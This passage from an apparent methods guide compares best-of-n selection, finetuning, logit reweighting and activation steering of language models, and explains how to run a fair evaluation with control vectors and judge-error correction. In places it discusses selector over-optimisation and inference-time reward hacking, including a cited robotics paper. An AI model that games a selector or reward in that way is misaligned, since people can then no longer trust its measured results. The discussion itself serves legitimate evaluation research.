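Gao and colleagues advise against comparing methods by their divergence, which would otherwise be a convenient way to compare the side effects of best-of-n, finetuning and steering. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, and some of a model's changes may have nothing to do with the target. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal. The invented developer's direct limits on quality and on agreement with true statements are therefore a better test of side effects.

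### Selector errors and over-optimisation

A larger n gives the selector more good replies to choose from, but also more bad replies that it overrates. Suppose 1% of replies are good, and the selector gives equally high scores to another 1% that are bad. With thousands of samples, about half of the top-scoring replies will be bad. If 60% of replies were good and the selector still overrated 1%, only about 2% of the top-scoring replies would be bad.

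*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proved that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a threshold, and tested four selectors on the small model Phi-3-Mini. With 8,192 samples per question on school mathematics problems, the weakest selector lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the strongest raised it by 13.1%. Larger selectors weren't always better, since one with 3 billion parameters beat one with 7 billion on harder mathematics.

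Gao and colleagues measured how the decline sets in. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model define the true quality of a reply. They then trained smaller selectors on its judgements. As n grew, the true quality of the selected replies rose and then fell, following

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

R is the gain in quality, and α and β depend on the selector. The researchers chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. R peaks at d = α/(2β). For a selector that peaks at n = 1,000, the formula predicts about 55% of the maximum gain at n = 4. Four samples therefore capture much of the benefit and leave little room for over-optimisation, unless the selector is very poor.

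In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the gain depends on the selector's training data. The gain grows roughly with the square root of either the divergence or log M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used in training. Going from 1,000 to a million comparisons doubles log M, which raises the maximum gain by only about 41%. This relationship closely fitted their experiments, which used selectors with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

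Developers who need a large n have several remedies. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalises replies that look atypical, where the selector is least reliable, and reports steady improvement as n grows. Developers can also choose among the replies at random, with better odds for higher scores. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies models that control robots, this method raised the rate of safely completed tasks from 48.7% to 53.0% in one setting.

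With only four samples, the more useful precaution is to compare the selector with a random choice among the same replies, because even light selection can make the replies worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists this immediate decline as one of the possible patterns.

### Training on the selected answers

The permission sheet caps best-of-n at four replies because the compute it needs grows with n. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) reduces that compute by abandoning weak replies before they are finished, and reports that this is 16 to 32 times as efficient. With four replies, the method could reduce compute by at most a factor of four.

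Training can remove the extra computation at run time. The developer samples many replies to each training question, keeps the best and finetunes the assistant on them. The assistant then generates only one reply per message. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta used best-of-n replies this way for its Llama 2 models. Sampling 16 replies to each of 150 training questions would take 2,400 generations, which the developer would run only once.

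Finetuning on the selected replies may work better than selecting at run time. As with context distillation, the developer can use the labels to pick the right replies, so the selector's mistakes matter less. Questions that never get a good reply still provide no training examples. The finetuned assistant might learn from the other questions to be more sceptical in general, but it might also keep endorsing the same myths. If the developer relies on an imperfect selector, training will teach the assistant to give the kinds of replies the selector picks, including wrong ones.

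### Changing the probabilities directly

Some methods, such as the prompt-strength formula described earlier, change the token scores (logits) after the model computes its activations and before it samples a token. These methods don't read or edit activations, so a fair comparison can count them as black-box, although many companies don't let customers alter the scores freely.

An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, propose a simple version called SWAI, which requires no training. It starts with texts labelled by style, such as polite and impolite requests, and gives every token a score for how typical it is of the target style. Apart from a small correction for rare tokens, the score is

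z = (log odds₁ − log odds₂) / √(1/c₁ + 1/c₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the token's counts in the target texts and the other texts, and the odds in each set are the token's count divided by the number of all other tokens in that set. If "thanks" appears 100 times in 10,000 tokens of polite text and 25 times in 10,000 tokens of other text, z is about 6.2. Counts of 4 and 1 have almost the same odds ratio but give a z of only 1.2, because counts that small could easily differ by chance.

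Before the model chooses each token, SWAI takes the 100 most likely candidates and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest z. In the Great Wall example, adding 1.5 to only the logit of "Actually" would raise its probability from 24% to 59%.

On Llama-3.1-8B, an LLM judge found that SWAI produced text at the intended reading level, out of three, 84.5% of the time, compared with 37.1% for prompting. For politeness, the figures were 77.2% and 56.7%. The token scores mattered, since shuffling them among the tokens lowered accuracy by 25 to 46 points. Human readers recognised the intended reading level less often than the judge did, 63% to 78% of the time depending on the level.

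The comparison with prompting is weak, however. An and colleagues used models without instruction training, which are bad at following prompts. A strength of 1.5 was also the best of the four they tried on the reading-level task. On toxicity, DExperts, an older method that uses two additional trained models, had a better balance of precision and recall.

SWAI also seems unsuitable for the invented assistant. It gives each token one fixed score, so it would promote "Actually" whether the user was right or wrong, and agreement with true statements would probably fall by more than 2 points. SWAI is a stronger alternative to steering when the goal is to change style or vocabulary. If a steering vector mainly makes certain words more likely, researchers should check whether raising those words' logits has the same effect.

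### Steering comparisons that include best-of-n

Few steering studies include best-of-n. AxBench, for instance, compares steering with prompting and finetuning only.

*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models…* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed comparison. In each of 32 rounds, its method, AISP, adds random noise to the last layer's activations, generates 32 replies and scores them with a reward model. It then shifts the noise for the next round towards values that produced high-scoring replies. Ordinary best-of-n also generated 1,024 replies in total.

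AISP achieved a higher average reward in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and selector. But its average lead was 0.53 when the same reward model selected and scored the replies, and only 0.20 when different reward models did. When GPT-4 judged pairs of replies, AISP was ahead in nine combinations, tied in two and behind in one, often by small margins. Some of the gain in reward was therefore probably over-optimisation.

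AISP is also barely a white-box method. The model multiplies its last activation by a matrix W to get the logits, so adding v to that activation adds W·v to the logits. The result is better evidence that searching in rounds helps than that intervening deep inside the network does.

Kanai and colleagues also tested RE-Control, which uses a small trained network to push activations towards a higher predicted reward. It scored below best-of-n in all 12 combinations, though it generates only one reply and best-of-n chose from 1,024.

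In *Pref-CTRL*, Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026) tested an improved version of RE-Control, which did slightly better than best-of-n. Three LLM judges compared each method's replies with ones that people had preferred. The new method won 85.7%, 84.3% and 73.6% of the time, compared with 85.3%, 78.9% and 72.1% for best-of-n. With 1,000 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of just over one point, so only the second gap is clearly more than chance. Ashrafi and colleagues don't state n or the selector, so it's hard to tell how strong their baseline was.

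Steering can also supply the varied samples. In *Fractional Reasoning via Latent Steering Vectors Improves Inference Time Compute*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) computed a vector from the difference between asking for detailed reasoning and asking for a direct answer, then generated replies at 20 different strengths. With the same number of replies and the same selector, this raised best-of-n's average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks from 50.1% to 57.1% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.6% to 72.5% on Qwen-2.5-7B. Some of the baseline figures came from other papers, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. The baseline also used the same prompt for every sample, although prompts asking for different amounts of reasoning would have been an easy black-box way to get similar variety.

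## Building and tuning the white-box method

The same rules apply to steering as to the other methods. The developer has to choose a direction, a layer, the tokens to edit and a strength, and one bad choice can make steering look useless. Using a carelessly built steering vector would therefore make the comparison unfair, just as using a hastily written prompt would.

### Difference-in-means

The simplest method subtracts the average activation without the wanted behaviour from the average with it, then adds the resulting vector v at strength α to each activation h:

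v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

h′ = h + α·v

Suppose an activation had only two numbers instead of thousands. In two conversations where the assistant corrects a false statement, the activations are (3, 2) and (5, 4), which average (4, 3). In two where it endorses the statement, they are (0, 1) and (2, 1), which average (1, 1). The steering vector is the difference between the averages, (3, 2). If the assistant is about to endorse another false statement and its activation is (1, 0), steering at strength 1 moves the activation to (4, 2), close to the average for corrections. Strength 5 would move it to (16, 10), far from all the activations in the examples.

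Every correction in the examples is also a disagreement, so this vector may just make the assistant disagree more, even with true statements. Suppose the first number measures disagreement and the second accuracy. Replies that agree with true statements might average (1, 3), and replies that wrongly contradict them (4, 1). If the developer adds as many of these replies as there were original examples, the good replies average (2.5, 3) and the bad ones (2.5, 1). The difference is (0, 2), which no longer contains any disagreement. In a real model, neither property will correspond to a single number, but the subtraction works the same way in any direction, provided the model represents accuracy separately from disagreement.

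Much of a steering vector may also be useless or harmful. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 70.5% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly without steering. Steering all 128 numbers in the output of one attention head (a subunit of the attention part) raised this to 73.7%, but steering just one of them raised it to 74.5%. The one they steered was the best of about 32 that the researchers tried, so part of its lead may be luck. Their full method compares each number across pairs of good and bad examples and edits up to 100 of the numbers that differ most consistently.

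### SAE features

An SAE supplies thousands of ready-made directions. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of feature values z, most of them zero, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ of the original:

z = σ(h·W_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = z·W_dec + b_dec

W_enc, b_enc, W_dec and b_dec are learned, and σ sets low values to zero. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives the usual training loss as ‖h − ĥ‖² + β·‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large feature values, which keeps most features at zero.

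To steer, the developer encodes the activation, sets one feature f to a chosen value c and decodes the result. The reconstruction is never perfect, so the developer also adds back the error h − ĥ. Otherwise the edit would remove whatever the SAE failed to capture. Nearly everything then cancels, leaving

h′ = h + (c − z_f)·d_f

where d_f is the feature's row in W_dec. Setting a feature is therefore the same as adding a fixed direction with a strength that depends on the token. If c is 6, a token where the feature is at 1.5 gets 4.5 times the direction, and a token where it is already at 6 gets nothing. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which argues that SAEs can beat simple baselines, steers this way. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues instead added the same multiple of d_f to every token.

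Choosing the feature is the difficult part. An SAE's features may not include the one a developer wants, and a feature that detects a concept may be poor at steering the model towards it. Wu and colleagues used their labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but steering got slightly worse.

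*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) argues that earlier studies got weak results because they steered with features that mainly respond to what the model reads, rather than features that mainly affect what it writes. For example, a feature that activates when a user mentions the Great Wall myth may do nothing to make the assistant correct the myth. One test of whether a feature affects the output, which takes little compute, is to turn it up and see which next tokens become more likely.

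*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* chooses features without interpreting them. It first measures how often each feature is active in texts that show the target behaviour and in a starting set of texts. If these shares are p and q, and H is the entropy of a yes-or-no event, the feature separates the two sets by

j = H((p + q)/2) − ½·H(p) − ½·H(q)

This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0.28 bits for shares of 80% and 20% but only 0.007 bits for 50% and 40%. The method then looks for the small set of features that would most reduce the sum of j over all features when added to the activations. It estimates this reduction from the SAE's weights, without generating any text.

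The method adds one feature at a time. For each candidate feature, it computes a slope e, how fast the total changes at first, and a curvature q, how quickly that effect wears off. The best amount to add is −e/q, which lowers the total by e²/(2q). With a slope of −4 and a curvature of 2, the method would add 2 units and lower the total by 4. When the curvature is tiny, the formula gives an enormous amount, so the method also excludes candidates that would push the activations too far from those of a reference set of texts.

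The test was to make a model ask a particular kind of question, out of seven kinds that included questions about causes and about alternatives. On Gemma-2-9B, the new SAE steering method produced the right kind 95% of the time on average when applied at layer 31, compared with 88% for an earlier SAE method and 82% for a prompt. At layer 20, both SAE methods scored about 86%, so the choice of layer mattered at least as much as the new way of choosing features. Steering also had an advantage over prompting in this comparison, because each steering figure uses the best of 34 combinations of strength and feature budget for each kind of question. Most of the prompt's deficit comes from one kind of question, which it produced only 26% of the time.

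In a separate test on harmful requests, only four of the ten most influential features were obviously related to safety or refusal. The others responded to phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". Someone choosing features by their labels would probably have skipped most of them.

### Trained vectors

Instead of computing a direction from averages, a developer can train one to produce the right replies. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with AxBench, trains one vector w to both detect a concept and bring it about. During training, each token i gets a detection score

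aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ·w)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The method averages the k highest scores in the text and adds that multiple of w to every activation. If the scores are 0, 0, 4 and 6 and k is 2, it adds 5w. The loss is the supervised loss from the finetuning section plus a penalty on all the scores outside the top k, which discourages w from responding to unrelated text. After training, the developer uses w like any other steering vector, with a fixed strength.

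RePS, the preference objective by Wu, Yu and colleagues, learns from pairs of replies, as DPO does. For a good reply y⁺ and a bad reply y⁻ to the same message x, it computes

Δ⁺ = (b/|y⁺|)·log p(y⁺|x) − (1/|y⁻|)·log p(y⁻|x)

The probabilities come from the steered model, and |y| is the length of a reply in tokens. The weight b is the original model's log probability for the bad reply minus its log probability for the good one, with a minimum of 1. Training therefore gives more weight to good replies that are unlikely under the original model. Unlike DPO, RePS doesn't constrain the trained model to stay close to the original.

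RePS also trains the vector to work in reverse. A second term, Δ⁻, swaps the two replies and removes the direction from the activations instead of adding it:

h′ = h − (ReLU(h·w)/‖w‖²)·w

If h is (4, 3) and w is (0, 2), this gives (4, 0). The loss for each pair is −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), where σ is the same function as in DPO. Wu, Yu and colleagues also randomly varied the steering strength during training, which made training more stable and the settings easier to tune.

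All these methods need new data for each behaviour. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training a network to generate the steering vector from a description such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax". The network is a shortened copy of the model it steers. The best version also reads that model's activations on the user's message, so the same description produces different vectors for different messages. It was trained on about 16,000 descriptions. On descriptions it hadn't seen, it scored higher on AxBench than ReFT-r1 vectors trained for the concept being tested, but not higher than prompting. A version given only the description, without the activations, scored about a third lower on the larger model. A developer with 200 conversations about one behaviour couldn't train such a network, but could use one that somebody else had trained for the same model.

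### Copying what a prompt does

Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), which Heyman and Vandeputte introduced in May 2026, starts from a prompt that already works. A prompt changes the model's activations, and anyone with white-box access can measure the change.

The developer first generates replies with the instruction in place and discards any that are incoherent or don't show the behaviour. For each personality trait, Heyman and Vandeputte sampled 1,000 replies, ten for each combination of 20 questions and five versions of the instruction. The developer then runs the model twice on each remaining reply, once with the question and instruction before it and once with only the question. Because the reply is the same in both runs, the developer can subtract the activations token by token to find what the instruction contributed at each point.

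The contributions varied widely between tokens. The instruction to flatter the user strongly affected tokens that mark sentence boundaries and tokens where the reply could still go either way, but barely affected many others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, so it strongly affects even tokens that a prompt would barely affect.

PSR imitates the uneven pattern with a direction z and a small gate, which decides from each token's activation how much of the direction to add:

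h′ᵢ = hᵢ + α·ReLU(hᵢ·w + b)·z

Training determines w, b and z. The gate might output 0 midway through "Great Wall of China" and 1.5 just before the assistant commits to "Yes" or "Actually". During training, α is the judge's score for how strongly the reply shows the behaviour. After training, α is the steering strength.

Heyman and Vandeputte tried two training goals. The first was to make the steered activations match the prompted ones at the steered layer and all later layers. The second was to make the prompted reply more probable, regardless of the activations. Matching activations worked better for personality traits but often failed for formatting instructions, apparently because one direction can't reproduce all the effects of such an instruction.

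Gating a single-layer vector raised the average trait score on Llama-3.1-8B from 50.1 to 74.7 at the same coherence as the prompt. The best version, which has a gate and a direction at every layer, also beat the prompt on AxBench. In the flattery test on a smaller Llama model, this version matched the prompted activations from layer 10 onwards more closely than a reworded version of the prompt did. Ungated steering at every layer scored almost as well on traits as the gated version, so the gate seems to matter most when a method edits only one layer. Later layers may redistribute a constant push to roughly the right tokens.

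The strongest of these white-box methods therefore works by copying a black-box one, prompting. It no longer needs the prompt in the model's input, its strength can be adjusted, and it can outperform the prompt because it learns only from the prompt's successes. But unless a stronger model writes the training replies, it needs a prompt that works at least sometimes, so it is unlikely to help where prompting fails completely. Its success is also poor evidence that researchers have found a means of control that prompting lacks.

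The closest black-box alternative to this method is context distillation, which finetunes the model on the same filtered replies. Heyman and Vandeputte didn't include it in their tests on personality traits, so those results can't show whether copying the activations works better than copying the words.

### Which text supplies the activations

Even plain difference-in-means depends heavily on where the activations come from. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) kept the form of steering fixed and changed only the text the model read and the tokens at which activations were recorded. It tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry or refusing requests. The table shows how often the steered answers were readable and hit the target.

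| Text the model reads | Last token | Average of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Averaging activations over finished answers that show the behaviour is a common way to build a vector, but it performed worst. The best vectors came from activations taken just before the model would begin its answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good vector captures what the model is about to do, while activations from a finished answer mostly reflect what it has already done. To test this, they took vectors built from the instruction, question and answer together and removed the component along the direction for what the model is about to do. Success fell by 8 to 22 points, depending on the model.

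They then improved the source of the vectors. The model reads an instruction, some examples and a new question, followed by the start of an answer that stops just before the target behaviour. They take the activation at that point and subtract the one for the same question and unfinished answer without the instruction or examples. On Gemma-2-9B, average vectors built this way succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 60.1% when they subtracted activations from contrasting examples and 28.8% when they subtracted nothing. The three methods ranked in the same order on the other two models. This is PSR's subtraction applied at a single token, so again the good direction is the effect of a prompt.

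These figures are the best over many combinations of layer and strength, so a developer with 20 trials should expect worse results. Prompt-only sources still did better when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions. They also mention an earlier study of a few personality traits that reached a different conclusion about the source text. The hypothetical developer should probably try both kinds of source.

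### Layer and strength

Researchers usually start with the middle layers, but the best layer varies with the model and the behaviour. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tried nine layers, spaced evenly from 10% to 90% of the model's depth. Heyman and Vandeputte's measurements suggest a way to choose a layer without running tuning trials and scoring the answers. They looked for the last layer at which a prompt still made a large new contribution to the activations. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that earlier researchers had found best for steering was that layer or the next one.

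Activations tend to be larger in later layers, so a strength that works at layer 10 may do nothing at layer 25. Expressing strength relative to the typical size of an activation corrects for this. Zhu and Zhu scaled every vector to length 1, then multiplied it by the average length of the activations at that layer and by 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10. Wu and colleagues used the highest activation of the concept as their unit instead.

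Zhu and Zhu scored all 36 combinations of nine layers and four strengths on 50 examples. They kept the one with the strongest behaviour among those that retained at least 80% of the model's general ability. This limit is looser than the invented developer's, which allows a quality loss of only 5%. With 20 trials, it makes sense to compare a few layers at one moderate strength, then try more strengths at the best layer. The strengths need to be spaced much more closely than factors of ten, because the useful range can be narrow.

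### Steering only the first tokens

Most methods edit every token of the answer. Zhu and Zhu tested prefix steering, which edits only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the first four of the answer. They used four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five tasks: refusing harmful requests, sounding positive, being polite, and two that required a particular format for the final answer to a mathematics problem.

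These short interventions often kept much of the effect of steering throughout generation and did less damage to general ability. Steering one token usually preserved more ability, while steering five gave stronger control. The effect could also last long after the intervention ended. In the formatting tasks, the model worked through the problem before giving the answer whose format the steering had changed. Steering gave stronger control than prompting over refusals and plain-text answers, while prompting did well on the other three tasks. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to put mathematical answers in a box, so an instruction to use plain text has to overcome that tendency.

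Their proof about a single attention head gives some reason to expect this. With the other activations held fixed and under a condition on the weights, they showed that changing one existing token can have exactly the same effect on the head's output as adding a token to the prompt. This is compatible with the earlier theorem that no prompt can exactly reproduce a steered activation, because the proof is about reproducing the effect of a prompt, not reproducing steering with a prompt, and covers only one head. The required change depends on the prompt and context, so they used ordinary difference-in-means vectors in the experiments.

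Steering fewer tokens usually calls for a higher strength. When only one position is still steered, Zhu and Zhu estimate that the strength should be multiplied by a later token's total attention to all the originally steered positions, divided by its attention to the remaining one. If the token attends to all of them equally, steering one position at strength 12.8 is roughly equivalent to steering 128 at strength 0.1. The developer shouldn't simply use this value, since matching full steering may also reproduce its side effects.

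*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* seems to suggest the opposite. In one experiment, it added a vector at a single token partway through a prepared text. SAE features at the next token hardly changed, so the paper concluded that a lasting effect requires repeated steering. But the experiment measured only the next token, and prefix steering may work largely through the words it produces. In an example from Zhu and Zhu, a model steered at one token began its reply with "Sorry" and then continued with a refusal, as it would in any reply that started that way. The first word also tends to decide the invented assistant's replies, so prefix steering is worth trying there. It is less promising for a behaviour that has to come up repeatedly in a long answer.

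### Over-steering

Weak steering has no visible effect. As the strength increases, the target behaviour appears, and then answers start to lose relevance. For example, the assistant might respond to a question about visiting the Great Wall with a fluent lecture on popular misconceptions. Stronger steering makes sentences incoherent, and at the extreme the model repeats one word or phrase until it reaches the length limit. By then the target behaviour has often disappeared too.

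One cause is that steering can produce an activation unlike any in the data, as strength 5 did in the two-dimensional example, and later layers may handle it badly. Repetition can also reinforce itself. If steering makes the model write a word, that word becomes part of the model's input and makes the same word more likely to appear again, while the vector raises its probability further.

The developer can detect the last stage with little compute by measuring the share of three-word sequences that occur more than once in an answer. This measure can't detect a fluent lecture that doesn't answer the question, so the developer still needs a judge to check relevance. The average can also hide failures, because one strength may suit short factual questions but ruin answers to open-ended ones.

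Some methods limit the damage by design. Setting an SAE feature to a fixed value adds nothing where the feature is already high enough. PSR's gate leaves many tokens almost unchanged, and Heyman and Vandeputte found that ungated steering at every layer seemed more prone to over-steering. Zhu and Zhu tested COAST, an existing method that rotates the activation towards the chosen direction without changing its length. The strength still has to be tuned in all of these methods.

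### The example's steering vector

The hypothetical developer spends 11 trials on a difference-in-means vector: five on its layer, four on its strength and two on steering only the first token or the first five. The developer splits nine more trials evenly among features from a ready-made SAE, a vector trained with RePS and a gated vector in the style of PSR. The training examples include both true and false statements, because early vectors built without true statements broke the 2-point limit.

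The RePS vector does best within both limits. On the 400 test questions, the assistant endorses 56 false statements, or 14%. That is better than the best prompt (18%), about the same as best-of-n (15%) and slightly worse than finetuning (12%).

The developer also tries a steering vector together with LoRA, using 12 of the combined method's 20 trials for the adapter and eight for the vector. The developer trains the adapter first and then trains a new vector on the finetuned assistant, because finetuning has changed the activations and the old vector may no longer fit. The assistant now endorses 36 false statements (9%), 12 fewer than with LoRA alone. A second black-box component might have helped just as much, but the developer has not yet tried LoRA with the best prompt.

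## Running the test and deciding who won

The hypothetical developer has chosen one version of each method, and LoRA with a steering vector has the lowest endorsement rate so far. Before declaring it the winner, the developer has to rule out luck, a disturbance that any vector would cause, and mistakes by the judge.

### Separate questions for tuning and testing

The invented developer's 150 training conversations, 50 practice questions and 400 test questions should not contain near copies of one another. If the Great Wall myth is in the training conversations and a test question rewords it, a finetuned model can pass by remembering the answer. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study of social norms, prevented this by keeping all examples about the same setting and behaviour in one set.

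The best practice score is also likely to be partly luck, as in the earlier example with 20 steering strengths. AxBench tests 14 strengths. If all of them truly score 1.0 and each measured average has a standard error of 0.2, the best one will typically score about 1.34 on the practice questions and about 1.0 on fresh ones. A single prompt that truly scores 1.2 would usually lose on the practice questions, although it is the better method.

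This problem becomes small with more practice questions. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tuned difference-in-means vectors for seven behaviours on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 68 to 300 practice questions per behaviour. On average, steering moved the probability of the intended answer by 0.125 on the practice questions and 0.124 on the test questions.

The limits on damage held up much less well. Raj allowed accuracy on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning to fall by 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, and accepted a setting only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy was within the limit. Of the 24 settings that passed the 1-point limit during tuning, 23 still changed the behaviour on fresh questions, but only nine also stayed within the limit. With the 3-point limit, 40 of 55 settings did both. The strict criterion probably caused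 some of the failures. If steering changes whether the model is right on 150 of 1,500 questions, with no net loss of accuracy, the interval still extends more than a point below zero.

The invented developer's 2-point limit has a similar weakness. Suppose steering changes the assistant's verdict on 4% of 400 true statements, and agreement falls by 1 point. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 3 points to a gain of 1. The measured fall is within the limit, but the true fall could be larger than 2 points. The developer should report the interval and, if the limit matters a lot, test more true statements.

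Some abilities that no limit covers will also be damaged. With the 3-point limit, Raj's steered models lost an average of 10 points on 64 mathematics problems that weren't used in the tuning, though the drop was clear in only 14 of 56 cases. It's therefore worth keeping at least one test of general ability out of the tuning.

Once the settings are fixed, every method answers the same test questions in one final run. The developer doesn't change a method's settings afterwards, even if it performs poorly. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) also fixed their thresholds and stopping rules before seeing the relevant outputs, and they recorded every failed or abandoned run. The invented developer should at least write down the main comparisons in advance, which are the vector against the best black-box method and the combined method against that same black-box method.

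### Control vectors

The final run should include random vectors. The developer draws a random direction, scales it to the same length as the steering vector and adds it at the same layer and tokens. If the random vector lowers the endorsement rate as much as the steering vector does, the improvement comes from disturbing the model and has little to do with the steering vector's direction. This is a realistic worry because the CLAS method did about as well with random directions on six of its 11 tasks.

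One random vector isn't enough as a baseline, because it can shift the measured behaviour itself. In a story-writing experiment, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that a single random vector shifted the behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another, though the intended vector still moved it 18 to 34 points relative to the random one. Raj used 20 random vectors for each setting, and their average effect was close to zero.

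Random vectors are a weak control, even in large numbers, and vectors built for unrelated behaviours are a better one. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any given direction is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Random vectors therefore contain very little of any direction that the model uses. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added non-random comparison vectors of equal size. On a Llama model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.82 and none of the comparison vectors exceeded 0.09. But on a Qwen model, three of the comparison vectors had effects of 0.61 to 0.67, compared with 0.54 for the intended vector and 0.18 for a random one. A developer who tested only the random vector would have attributed the Qwen result to the chosen direction.

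Luo and colleagues made the control stricter in two ways. They scaled each vector to change the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same KL divergence, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts. They also built vectors from shuffled labels, randomly choosing which reply in each pair of examples counted as the good one. On Qwen3-14B, their vector against sycophancy beat all 320 random directions, but four of the 320 shuffled vectors beat it. Those four were near-copies of the original vector, with cosines above 0.8. Shuffling can leave much of the intended direction in place, so researchers who use this control should report each shuffled vector's cosine with the original.

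A vector can pass all these tests and still control the wrong thing. Gao, Peng and colleagues built vectors from multiple-choice questions in which, for example, C always meant "expected", then changed which letter went with which meaning. On their main dataset, steering followed the old letter more than the meaning under all five new assignments, though on another dataset it followed the meaning. Among the published vectors they tested, the refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but no clear effect on written answers to open-ended questions. The invented developer avoids this problem by scoring free-text replies, which are what users will see.

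### Checking the judge

Free-text replies need a judge, and the judge's errors can easily be larger than the gap between two methods. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to prompt wording, preference for answers in a certain position, and bias from the judge's own knowledge as sources of error. The hypothetical developer can reduce the last of these by giving the judge the correct fact along with each reply.

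In AxBench, the instructions given to the judge mattered a lot. Wu and colleagues first asked it for a single overall rating, but it usually ignored a missing concept if the answer followed the user's instruction. Asking for three separate ratings, and having the judge explain each one before giving it, worked much better.

The judge still gave some odd ratings. *Steering LLMs?* reports several answers that received 0 for the concept even though they contained it or something close to it. A model steered towards "training" drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", meaning muscle growth. Another filled a restaurant tip calculation with gold, silver and bronze medals. A third, steered towards Spain, wrote a code comment in Spanish, though this case is debatable because the concept was Spain, not Spanish. These three zeros didn't change the overall scores, because each answer also received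 0 for fluency or relevance. A fourth zero did matter. A model steered towards "cavalry" brought a horse into its answer to a question about a chicken, and a concept rating of 1 would have raised its overall score from 0 to 1.

To test whether such errors favour some methods, the researchers ran a small trial with Danish bachelor students. The students tended to be more generous than the judge on some ratings. The researchers found no clear evidence of bias, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest bias.

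Later studies have found both reliable and unreliable LLM judges. In Gao, Peng and colleagues' study, the median score of three LLM judges on 180 replies had a correlation of 0.93 with the scores of people who didn't know which method had produced each reply. Luo and colleagues' judge scored 0.56 against three human raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so they treated its results as descriptive only. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested whether a label in the prompt sways judges deciding if two records describe the same thing. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.87 with people's scores for pairs labelled as different, but only 0.23 to 0.41 for matching pairs. People gave nearly all the matching pairs high scores, which lowers a correlation by itself, so the evidence for bias is suggestive at best. Still, hiding the method's name and any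 expected result from the judge has no downside.

What matters most for a comparison is whether the judge makes the same errors on both methods. Suppose it catches 90% of real endorsements and wrongly flags 5% of other replies. A true rate of 12% then appears as 0.9 × 12% + 0.05 × 88% = 15.2%, and a true rate of 9% as about 12.7%. The gap shrinks slightly but the order stays the same. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend undoing the distortion with

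true rate = (judged rate − f) / (s − f)

where s is the share of real endorsements that the judge catches and f is the share of other replies that it flags. For the first figure, this gives (0.152 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05) = 0.12.

Now suppose that steering makes endorsements vaguer, so the judge catches only 65% of them. A steered model with a true rate of 12% would then have a measured rate of 12.2%. It would look 3 points better than LoRA even though it was no better.

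In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but two LLM judges scored it about 12 and 13 points lower. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the same pair of error rates put Gemma even further behind, by 22 and 33 points. Researchers therefore have to measure the judge's errors separately for each method.

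That takes many human labels. Lee and colleagues calculate that for a judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, it can take about 200 labelled answers to get an interval 10 points wide, which is too wide to settle a 3-point gap. It is more efficient to have people read the replies to questions where the judge scored the two methods differently, because those decide the comparison. In the invented example, LoRA and the combined method differ on 40 questions. Two people who don't know which method produced which reply can read these in an afternoon, with a third to settle disagreements. They should also read the replies to a random sample of the other 360 questions, in case the judge missed a difference.

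### The verdict on the invented example

Suppose the readers confirm the judge's decisions. The final results are as follows, with every method inside both limits on damage:

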